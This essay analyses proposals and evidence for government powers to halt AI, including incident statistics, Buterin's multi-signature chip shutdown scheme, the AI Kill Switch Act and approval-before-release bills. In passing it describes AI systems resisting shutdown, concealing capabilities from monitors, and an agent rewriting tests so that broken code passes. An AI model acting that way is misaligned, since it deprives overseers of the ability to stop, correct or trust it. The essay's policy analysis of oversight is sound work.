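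Governments can sometimes act quickly. The Commerce Department issued its June order against Anthropic three days after the company released Fable 5 to the public. But that order applied to a single American company, which obeyed. If several rival companies or countries had to stop together, they would need agreed rules and ways to check on one another, which would take longer than three days to set up.

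Delay also makes a halt harder to enforce, because the later it begins, the more computers inspectors have to watch. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leading developer's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half.

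### How often harmful AI goes unstopped

If missed halts were much more common than mistaken ones, that would be a reason to make halting easier. Perez (2026), a law professor, offers some evidence in *The Law of Stop*. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, and asked what, if anything, had stopped each system. He dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system, not counting withdrawals after the harm was complete.

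Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped those 972 systems. In 340 cases someone could have but didn't. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For example, no institution had the job of suspending COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. American courts used it in bail and sentencing for years, although critics had documented its errors and racial bias.

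Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident without seeing the other's answers, following instructions that Perez had fixed beforehand. They agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements by a set procedure and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and reclassified five.

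The finding that most systems went unstopped is fairly secure, since deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the unstopped share to about 86%. The split between legal and technical gaps is less secure because Perez counted deepfakes and other harmful content as a legal problem, even though platforms can't reliably screen for it. A reader who gives that limitation more weight would call many of these gaps technical.

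Even the secure finding doesn't show that missed halts outnumber mistaken ones. A catalogue of harms leaves out harmless systems that people wrongly shut down, and probably many dangers that people quietly averted. Also, not every system that kept running is a missed halt. In one incident, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and some bruises, and then went back to its patrol, but no official could have ordered a halt in time.

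The incidents are an even poorer guide to halting frontier development. Most involve deepfakes, defamation, biased decisions or similar harms from systems already in use, whereas a halt on training would aim to prevent harm that has not happened yet. Only 120 involve agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, and Perez found just two in which a system resisted being stopped. The usual pattern also reverses for agentic systems, with technology the missing element in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents. If this small group is representative, legal authority alone won't be enough to stop the systems that Barnett and Scher fear.

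In 340 cases, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. Perez compares such failures to an accident near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell on a station escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though it would have taken almost no effort. He died ten days later. Officials may therefore fail to use a prepared power when they should, which is a problem for supporters, but critics also can't assume that officials will use it whenever they can.

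### Acting late and harshly

Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to act "hamfisted" and too harshly once people realise how much AI is about to change. It would probably do so because it couldn't tell which systems were dangerous. Suppose ten companies run similar models and one model has a dangerous flaw. A government with a good testing team can find and suspend that model. A government without one has to suspend all ten or none, and after a frightening incident it will probably suspend all ten.

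After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked this "blanket moratorium", faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and Perez cites an estimate that about 60,000 jobs disappeared.

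The department could issue that order quickly, but the order was still blunt, and the judge found that the department had not assessed individual rigs. A government that makes halts legally easier without learning more about the systems it regulates could therefore impose the kind of halt that Winter and Bullock want to avoid.

More precise tools can make intervention gentler. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature in 2023, the company sent the cars a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road.

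The evidence for this argument is still thin. Examples of overreaction leave out unprepared governments that did nothing, sometimes with good results. Winter and Bullock themselves think the US government's hands-off treatment of the early internet has held up well. The argument also supports hiring testers and collecting information more strongly than it supports creating a general power to halt, which fits Winter and Bullock's refusal to recommend wider emergency powers.

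### Stopping later instead of banning now

Preparation might even reduce early restrictions, because people who trust that society can stop AI later have less reason to demand a ban now. Winter and Bullock's plan pairs preparation with light early regulation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a new kind of AI has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will cause a loss of 1,000 unless someone stops it. Banning it now costs 80 in lost benefits. The alternative is to wait until the evidence is clear and order a halt, at a cost of 50, only if the AI proves dangerous. If q is the chance that the later halt succeeds, the expected cost of waiting is

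0.1 × (50 + (1 − q) × 1,000)

| Chance that a later halt succeeds (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | Wait |
| 50% | 55 | Wait |
| 20% | 85 | Ban now |

Waiting is better as long as q, the chance that a dangerous case is halted, is above 25%. That chance depends on people as well as equipment. If the equipment works 90% of the time but the president would order a halt in only one dangerous case out of five, q is 18%. Anyone who expects the president to act that rarely will want a ban now, even if the equipment always works.

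Conversely, developers may worry that an official would use the power against harmless models. If they expect a loss of 90 from such abuse, then even with a halt that succeeds 90% of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 105, compared with 100 if there were no power to halt. So readiness can replace an early ban only if people trust the official to act when there is danger and to leave AI alone otherwise.

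No government has built enough capacity to test this argument, and people's stated views differ. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many signers of the employees' statement, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down but didn't want a pause. Barnett and Scher, however, already favour a halt and see the Off Switch as preparation for it.

Before the Hugging Face breach, Mowshowitz opposed forcing companies to slow down, partly because he thought it premature and partly because the tools for doing it were poor. Better tools would have removed the second reason, which suggests that readiness could sometimes lead to earlier restrictions.

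### Waiting too long

A government that believes it can stop AI at any time may let development run closer to danger than it otherwise would. In the calculation above, waiting makes sense only while q stays above 25%. But q falls as algorithms improve and open-weight models spread, and officials may not notice when it has fallen too far. One of Barnett and Scher's unanswered questions is how much spread would make an Off Switch unworkable. They also warn that officials will have to act on forecasts, because humanity loses if they press the switch too late.

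Nate Soares of MIRI thought the employees' statement was too soft for this reason. He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the signers should have been able to write "stop", but he thought many people would not have signed a statement that used the word.

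Some supporters expect a smaller disaster to create the political will in time. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), legislators called recent cases of AI agents hacking companies a warning shot. But Barnett and Scher observe that evidence that convinces some people often fails to convince others, so relying on an incident to settle the argument is risky.

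Governments could reduce the danger of waiting by deciding beforehand what would make them act. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. These would make it harder for officials to keep postponing the decision, provided they chose a trigger early enough and could tell when it had happened.

### What restraint would cost

Carlsmith wants society to be able to restrain AI, which he calls "building the brakes", but he acknowledges that even a perfectly run halt would delay AI's benefits. During the delay, people would keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and civilisation would stay exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

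Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for the first few years, though maybe not for decades. He therefore criticises advocates who would keep a halt in place until somebody proves that AI is safe.

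Real halts would bring other dangers, and he worries most about the concentration of power. Within a country, a regulator can approve or stop AI development without building any AI, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without making them. Rival countries have no neutral regulator above them, so an international halt might push AI development into a single project or depend on one country's military dominance. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states, and a badly run halt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

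Carlsmith is also less confident than Barnett and Scher that a halt could last. He thinks a large coalition of countries could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips. A halt lasting decades would also have to restrict research on algorithms, which is much easier to hide than a data centre, and the surveillance needed to find it would itself be frightening.

Restarting development safely would be difficult too. An international body might have to examine a country's most secret methods before approving its next model, and the US would expect the body's Chinese staff to leak them. Keeping enforcement capacity ready is therefore a more realistic plan for a halt of a few years than for the decades-long moratorium that Barnett and Scher think may be necessary.

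## The case for keeping the ability to stop AI but limiting who can use it

A government can have the equipment and trained staff to stop an AI model without letting any one official order a halt at will. Supporters of this middle position accept that a slow halt may come too late and that an easy one invites abuse. They want halts to be difficult mainly for officials who have no good reason to order them.

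A good restriction on the power to stop AI has to obstruct an official who lacks evidence, or who wants to hurt one company, more than an official who faces a real danger. Extra paperwork alone can't do that, because in the simple threshold model it discourages honest and self-interested officials equally. Some proposals include no new emergency powers. Others would build a shutdown mechanism that nobody can use against a single company, or would set out in law what an official must show before ordering a halt.

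### Knowledge without new emergency powers

Emergency powers were a central subject of AI governance research for years, but Winter and Bullock left them out of their plan because they could be abused. In the contract dispute with Anthropic that they cite, the US government took or threatened steps to shut the company out of the defence supply chain and to force changes to its model. A president might need to take both steps in a real emergency. But a broad emergency power is equally useful for punishing a company, so expanding it helps unjustified halts as much as justified ones.

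Testing staff are different because a government that can judge accurately whether a model is dangerous will protect people better, but would struggle to use that skill to oppress anyone. Winter and Bullock concede that good testing might contribute to bad outcomes in some situations, but think those situations are unlikely.

Better information doesn't by itself lower the threshold for halting a model, but it can change how many models are halted. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and nobody can tell which. An honest official with a threshold of 5% would halt all 100, and one with a threshold of 15% would halt none. Now suppose both officials get a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. It flags 18 models, nine of them dangerous, so a flagged model has a 50% chance of being dangerous and an unflagged one has a chance of about 1%. Both officials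 now halt only the flagged models, so the number of halts falls from 100 to 18 under the cautious official and rises from zero to 18 under the reluctant one.

Information can also make it easier to stop an AI system, but only when it shows a problem. An official with a damning test result needs less time to persuade the lawyers and has a better answer for angry users. A good restriction should work much like this, but this works only if other people can see the results. Winter and Bullock would have developers publish some information and report more sensitive details privately to the government. An official with a grudge could then claim that secret evidence justifies a halt. Publishing results for every comparable model would make it much harder to single out one company for a flaw that its competitors share.

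The weakness of this approach is that officials might know exactly which model to stop but lack clear legal authority to stop it. They would then have to ask the company to stop voluntarily, rely on a broad reading of an old statute or wait for Congress. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023. They use the figure to argue against hastily overriding state AI laws, but it also suggests that a government without emergency powers may not get them in time.

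The government has sometimes relied on emergency law even to gather information. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate the burden at about one email every few months from each of five companies. But some conservatives objected to the rule's reliance on the Defense Production Act, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. An ordinary reporting law would avoid this problem.

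Legislators have already begun to combine information-gathering with stronger powers. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides presents as a response to the AI employees' July statement, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act went further. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes it as a "visibility bill at heart" that also contained an emergency authority. LawAI, the legal think tank where Winter and Bullock work, opposed the larger bill from which FRONTIER came, but said that a version with "somewhat stronger federal authorities" and narrower limits on state law would be an excellent first step. So it may be hard in Congress to keep learning about AI separate from being able to stop it, even among people who see the case for separating them.

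### A switch that stops everyone

Vitalik Buterin would limit abuse through engineering. His programme, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (d/acc), would speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to central authorities. In January 2025, he answered critics of the programme in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). They thought superintelligence might be only a few years away, and said that the programme would take too long and that somebody also had to slow the dangerous technologies down.

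Buterin's preferred form of regulation was legal liability for harm. If convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years. He thought a year of work with wartime urgency could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The pause would be "soft" because consumer computers would keep running.

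Governments could prepare for this by registering industrial AI hardware and checking where it is. Buterin also describes a more advanced method, in which manufacturers would put a secure chip in every industrial AI machine. The machine would keep running only if it received digital signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any body withheld its signature, the machines would stop.

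The same signatures would work on every machine, so an official couldn't turn off one company's data centres and leave a competitor's running. Signatures released for the competitor would also restart the machines of the company the official wanted to punish. A government also couldn't easily exempt its own army. This matters a lot to Buterin because he thinks military projects are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them. He argues that shutdowns ordered by law, without a technical barrier, are much more likely to include such exemptions.

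This protects strongly against politically motivated halts aimed at one company and protectionist halts that favour domestic firms, but it doesn't remove every private motive for a halt. A country with few data centres would lose less from a worldwide pause than the United States would, so its government might press an international body to withhold a signature. The body could also threaten to stop the world's machines unless it got something it wanted.

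The design also hinders many good halts. If one model has a dangerous flaw, the signatories can't stop only that model, and they can't exempt a hospital's machines from the shutdown. An honest official would therefore use the switch only if they expected an enormous disaster. That threshold is reasonable for a superintelligent system that has escaped control, but it makes the switch useless against a flaw that threatens a few hospitals.

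How easily a pause starts depends on the number of signatures required. In an invented example, each body has a 5% chance in a given year of refusing to sign when there is no serious danger and a 60% chance when there is, and the bodies decide independently.

| Rule for keeping the machines on | Chance of a mistaken pause in a year | Chance of a pause when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | 14% | 94% |
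| At least two must sign | 0.7% | 65% |
| One signature is enough | 0.01% | 22% |

Buterin's rule, in the top row, requires three bodies to agree before anyone can continue AI, not before anyone can stop it. It therefore guards well against missed halts but poorly against premature ones. Requiring two signatures for a pause would nearly eliminate mistaken pauses in this example, but more than a third of real dangers would no longer lead to one. In practice the bodies would probably hear the same warnings and face the same lobbying, so their errors would tend to coincide.

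Ending a pause would be harder than starting one, because all three bodies would have to sign again. Buterin wants a pause of one or two years, but the signature rule has no time limit. A body that lost its funding or its signing keys could also stop the machines by accident.

Buterin admits that the scheme has gaps and is only a temporary measure. He expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer can do today. His method also depends on secure hardware, and Barnett and colleagues rated chips that enforce limits on their own use as far from ready. A worldwide switch would prevent selective use of the switch itself, but it would leave other ways to halt AI in place, such as a government using ordinary law against a company it disliked.

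### The AI Kill Switch Act

Legal conditions let officials stop one model and spare the rest, so those conditions have to prevent favouritism by other means. The AI Kill Switch Act is a useful test because its text sets out the whole procedure. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, linked the bill to the breach OpenAI had just disclosed, although the draft is dated 13 July.

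The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, so the dollar threshold needn't go out of date as California's 2024 threshold would have. The bill appears not to cover models that a company uses only internally.

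The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off particular users or shut the model down completely. The Secretary would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights, which would make a mistaken shutdown easier to reverse. The bill lists ways to restrict running or accessing a model, but it doesn't mention stopping training.

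Before ordering anything, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither has to agree. The Secretary must also determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The US House of Representatives text lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
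- concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last item is broad enough to cover any case in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to repair some software until it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken software passes. Read literally, the definition covers this even if nobody is hurt and the programmer undoes the change in five minutes. A court might read it more narrowly because the bill's examples of loss of control are more serious, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. But the definition sets no minimum level of harm, so an official wanting an excuse to act against a large AI company could probably find a qualifying incident within days.

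Yet the bill would block some well-justified halts. If government testers found before release that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the Secretary couldn't use the emergency power, because no incident would have occurred outside testing. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary slow or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires something to have gone wrong already, however trivial.

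Proportionality is a better safeguard. Any action the Secretary orders must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so an order to shut down a whole model because an agent rewrote some tests should fail in court. The rule can also restrain honest officials, because their orders must be proportionate to the incident rather than to the wider danger. If a minor incident reveals that a model could do something terrible next month, the company could argue that only a minor response is lawful.

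The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. This rule keeps a necessary halt from lapsing because an overworked department missed a deadline, but it also lets a vindictive official reject the first appeal without explaining why.

The company can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, without first seeking reconsideration. Appeals courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider it. But the bill gives the court no deadline for deciding, and disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, one day's maximum penalty is about two weeks' revenue.

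The Secretary must also send Congress a report explaining the incident, the decision and the action ordered. The bill sets no specific deadline and doesn't require a public version. A report might embarrass an official who acted without good reason, but its effect would depend on whether the majority in Congress wanted to criticise the administration.

The bill's most serious omission is an end date for orders, so the Secretary never has to make a new finding to keep one in force. If orders had to be renewed every two weeks, an honest official could easily justify renewal while the danger lasted, because the evidence would still be there, but an official acting on a weak excuse would have to defend it again each time. The bill also leaves older powers over AI companies in place, so a government that wanted to avoid these conditions could still try sending a letter under export law, as it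 did in June.

### Amodei's conditions

Two days before the June order against Anthropic, Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for a legal power to block dangerous AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares this power to the Federal Aviation Administration's authority to ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the largest models, and the government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

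Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, Amodei's proposal would let officials act before an incident. It would also require outside evidence, which makes good halts easier to distinguish from bad ones. Officials who sincerely fear a model can order a test, but dislike of its maker isn't enough to halt it unless an independent tester finds a problem.

Anthropic's more detailed plan (2026) gives legislators several protections to choose from. One would require the agency to seek a remedy in court instead of imposing it. If catastrophe seemed imminent, a temporary order could take effect immediately but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would allow a halt to begin quickly whether or not evidence supported it, but a halt without evidence would end when the order lapsed.

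Another option would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the danger. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. This would prevent officials from acting on an invented danger, but would leave them powerless when they knew of a real one that the evaluators had missed. For instance, weeks after a model passed every test, intelligence officers might learn that criminals had found a way around its safeguards.

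Anthropic would also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and would give developers a fast route to court. The equal-standard rule addresses the complaint about the June order, since Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. He called the order "standardless" and presumably not what Amodei had in mind.

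These protections move much of the power to the evaluators. Anthropic warns that companies may shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. Politicians could interfere with this process too, by licensing only evaluators they trusted to give the answer they wanted.

Amodei has an obvious interest in rules that would limit how the government can treat his company. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Large companies can afford tests more easily than small ones, but Anthropic's plan applies only to developers that use very large amounts of computation and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so new companies would be exempt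 until they became large.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Schiff had argued in September that Congress must not leave AI companies to regulate themselves as it had social media companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for independent monitors inside every major AI company, whether or not the company volunteered.

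Under an approval rule, officials can keep a new model off the market just by withholding a signature. This helps when testers need more time to understand a model, but it helps a biased official at least as much, since a slow review looks like diligence and leaves the company with no order to challenge. But because every developer has to pass the same review, a company can compare its treatment with its rivals', which is harder to do with emergency orders when they are rare.

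Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A written rule could make abuse harder than it is under informal approval by requiring officials to give reasons and meet a deadline. But deadlines create a problem if missing one counts as approval. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework under which the evaluator couldn't block a release and the developer could go ahead if testing ran late. A company with a dangerous model would then benefit from an understaffed agency. If every release needed approval, the same staff shortage would hold back harmless models. A deadline that the agency could extend only a limited number of times, and only by publishing its reasons, would reduce both risks.

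None of these bills is law, and they are at different stages:

| Bill | Main power to stop AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to slow or shut down a model after an incident | Introduced in the House in July by a Democrat and a Republican; no reported action since |
| FRONTIER Act | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan; the Republican who co-led the original hasn't formally joined |
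| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Power to block release, plus emergency halting orders | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Senators were also negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, and would have overridden state AI laws. FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would all leave stronger state laws in place.

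The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may help Schiff and Trahan, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

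## Whether governments use a power more once it is ready

Limits on who may order a halt matter only if officials respond to how difficult the order is to give. In the simple threshold model they always do, but the model can't be used to estimate how often difficulty stops them. Governments have halted AI too rarely to estimate this from past cases, so researchers have instead studied states of emergency, internet shutdowns, armed forces and police weapons. Most of these studies found that governments used a power more when it was easier to use or more rewarding.

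### Governments build the powers they expect to use

Suppose ten governments buy equipment for blocking websites and ten don't. Over the next five years, each government with the equipment blocks 100 sites and each government without it blocks ten. Having the equipment may have led the first group to block more, but governments that already plan to block websites are also the most likely to buy it, and they might have found another way to block sites without it. This problem, called reverse causation, affects almost every comparison between governments that have a power and governments that lack it.

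The Russian government censored the internet before it built a central system for doing so. From 2012 it kept a national list of banned sites, but each internet provider blocked them in its own way, with uneven results. A law signed in May 2019 made providers install filtering devices that Roskomnadzor, the state communications agency, supplies and controls. Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, studied the devices by sending traffic through three home connections in Russia and probing four million Russian internet addresses from abroad. More than a million of those addresses were behind at least one device.

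The first recorded use of the filtering devices came in March 2021, when Russia slowed Twitter across the country to make the company remove content. The next big step followed the invasion of Ukraine, when providers began slowing Twitter on 26 February 2022 and were blocking both Twitter and Facebook by 4 March, according to *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) by OONI, a project that measures censorship. The Insider reported that Roskomnadzor used the devices in 2023 against VPNs, which people use to get round such blocks.

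These measurements are good evidence of what Russia blocked, but nobody can tell how much of the extra blocking after the invasion the equipment caused. The government also wanted much more censorship by then, and there is no way to observe what it would have blocked without the devices. Xue and colleagues do show that the equipment changed how officials could block. The official list didn't include Twitter in 2021, or a relay of the anonymity network Tor that the devices began blocking that December. Roskomnadzor could now act nationwide and at once, without relying on the providers' skill or adding an entry to the list.

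American officials have sometimes argued openly for using the capacity they have built. In 1993 General Colin Powell was sceptical about intervening in Bosnia. Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, asked him what the point was of having a "superb military" that the country couldn't use, as Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025) recounts.

Fordham (2004), in *A Very Sharp Sword*, tested whether this attitude is reflected in the historical record and found that the US uses force more often when its military capabilities are greater. He also checked for reverse causation, since leaders who expect a conflict may buy weapons for it. Past uses of force did influence what the US built, but he found only weak evidence that leaders could anticipate their current needs. This makes it more plausible that capability itself encouraged the use of force, but it doesn't settle the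 matter, because a president can want a large military for an assertive foreign policy without foreseeing any particular crisis.

The same doubt applies to a newer comparison of many countries, summarised in War on the Rocks. Countries with big navies were more likely to fight wars, even after adjusting for size, overall spending and distance from one another. But a country that expects to fight far from home has more reason to build a big navy.

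### Giving police Tasers

A better test is to give a power to people who didn't choose to have it and see what they do. Two studies of police came close to this with Tasers, which stun people with an electric charge.

*The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, by Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with the City of London police, who cover the capital's financial district. Between June 2016 and June 2017, the researchers assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 randomly chosen shifts and compared these with 400 shifts without Tasers. The officers with Tasers used force 48% more often. Because the shifts were chosen at random, a prior wish to use force can't explain the difference.

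However, "force" here included handcuffing and physical restraint. According to the University of Cambridge, officers drew their Tasers only nine times in the year and fired them twice. The researchers think suspects became more aggressive when they saw a Taser, and officers then responded more forcefully. That is a different mechanism from officers using a power more because it has become easier to use. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected that the City force was small and unusual, with fewer than 700 officers (PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*).

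The Chicago police provide a closer test of what happens when officers get a new option. In March 2010 the department issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers. Until then, only sergeants and field training officers had been given them. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) compares the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among the sergeants and trainers. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a rise in crime.

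In the first two and a half years, the new Tasers raised patrol officers' total use of force by just over 10%, although the result was only marginally significant. Officers mostly used Tasers in addition to other kinds of force, and there was no statistically significant drop in how often they fired their guns. These findings fit poorly with the argument that more precise tools make intervention gentler.

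In late 2012 the department bought a new model of Taser and retrained its officers. The manufacturer's training materials now covered health risks and an officer's personal liability for excessive force. After that, Tasers did replace other kinds of force, though still not firearms. Ba and Grogger estimate that having Tasers reduced total force by 14%.

The fall depends heavily on the comparison group. Patrol officers recorded 2.59 incidents of force per 100 officers a month before they had Tasers and 2.63 after the retraining, almost the same rate. The sergeants' rate rose from 1.62 to 2.03 over that time. So Tasers reduced force only if the patrol officers' rate would otherwise have risen as the sergeants' did. The department also retrained both groups at once, so the effect of the training is hard to isolate. Even so, the early increase didn't last, although the officers kept the weapons.

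### States of emergency

A state of emergency resembles an AI halt more than an arrest does, because political leaders declare it, usually in public and for the whole country. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied these declarations for years, using an index that scores each constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and how much it gains from one. Ease depends partly on whether parliament must agree and how many grounds for an emergency the constitution lists. The gain is larger if the government may then dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. Greater ease corresponds roughly to a lower activation cost K in the threshold model. The gain includes the private gain b, though some of the extra powers may also help in a real disaster.

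At least 137 countries were under a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, found that where declaring an emergency was easier, governments did so more often in response to natural disasters but not in response to political turmoil. A likely explanation is that a government fighting for its own survival will declare an emergency almost no matter how hard it is to do so. The threshold model can show the same pattern, because an activation cost matters less when the loss at stake is larger. An activation cost of 60 raises the threshold by six percentage points if the loss is 1,000, but by only 0.6 points if it is 10,000.

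Their simple counts also show that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declare emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. Governments without these provisions usually rely on ordinary statutes. Leaving emergency powers out of a constitution therefore doesn't prevent governments from declaring emergencies, and including them may restrain their use, as Rozenshtein hopes a statute on AI would. But these counts don't adjust for other differences between the countries.

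The Covid pandemic allowed a better test because it reached almost every country within weeks, and governments couldn't have written their constitutions with it in mind. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) followed 158 countries day by day and found that the power a government gained by declaring an emergency strongly predicted whether it declared one. An extra 0.1 on the score for this gain, which runs from 0 to 1, went with slightly more than double the odds of declaring on a given day.

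The result for ease was not statistically significant, and it was very imprecise. An extra 0.1 on the ease score was associated with about 40% higher odds of declaring, with a margin of error from about 25% lower odds to 2.7 times higher. The pandemic data therefore can't show whether ease mattered.

In Bjørnskov and Voigt's estimates, governments became more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose, which contradicts their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant". The pandemic's timing solves only part of the problem of reverse causation, because countries that gave their leaders sweeping emergency powers long ago may have a political culture that makes leaders more willing to use them.

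Some governments restricted people just as severely without declaring an emergency. India imposed a national lockdown by executive decree, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees. Among democracies where an emergency brought few extra powers, 79% of those with weak decree powers declared one, compared with 41% of those with strong decree powers. Counting only declarations would therefore overstate Argentina's restraint. Counting AI halts under a new statute could mislead in the opposite direction if officials issued the same number of orders as before but used the statute instead of improvising under export law.

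Countries better prepared for pandemics were less likely to declare a Covid emergency, according to research reported on idw, a German science news service. This is evidence against the idea that readiness encourages use. Pandemic preparation presumably includes measures such as testing and hospital planning, which give a government other ways to respond. The result supports hiring people who can test AI models, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a government prepares specifically to halt AI.

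### Internet shutdowns at elections

Freyburg and Garbe (2018), in *Blocking the Bottleneck*, examined 33 elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. They expected governments to shut down the internet more readily where the state owned most of at least one internet provider, because the government could order its own company to do it. They counted blocking or slowing major platforms as a shutdown, as well as cutting off all access.

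State ownership of an internet provider made almost no difference on its own. Governments shut down the internet at 6 of 20 elections where the state owned a provider and at 4 of 13 where it did not. But a clear pattern appeared once Freyburg and Garbe accounted for the type of government and for election violence by people outside the government.

| Conditions | Elections | Elections with a shutdown |
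|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with a state-owned provider | 6 | 6 |
| Democracy with a state-owned provider | 14 | 0 |
| No state-owned provider, election violence | 4 | 4 |
| No state-owned provider, no election violence | 9 | 0 |

Autocracies that had their own internet provider interfered with the internet whether or not an election was violent, while governments without one interfered only when there was violence. Togo's 2015 presidential election, for example, passed without major incidents, but the president disrupted the internet anyway. This pattern is consistent with a lower threshold, at least among autocracies.

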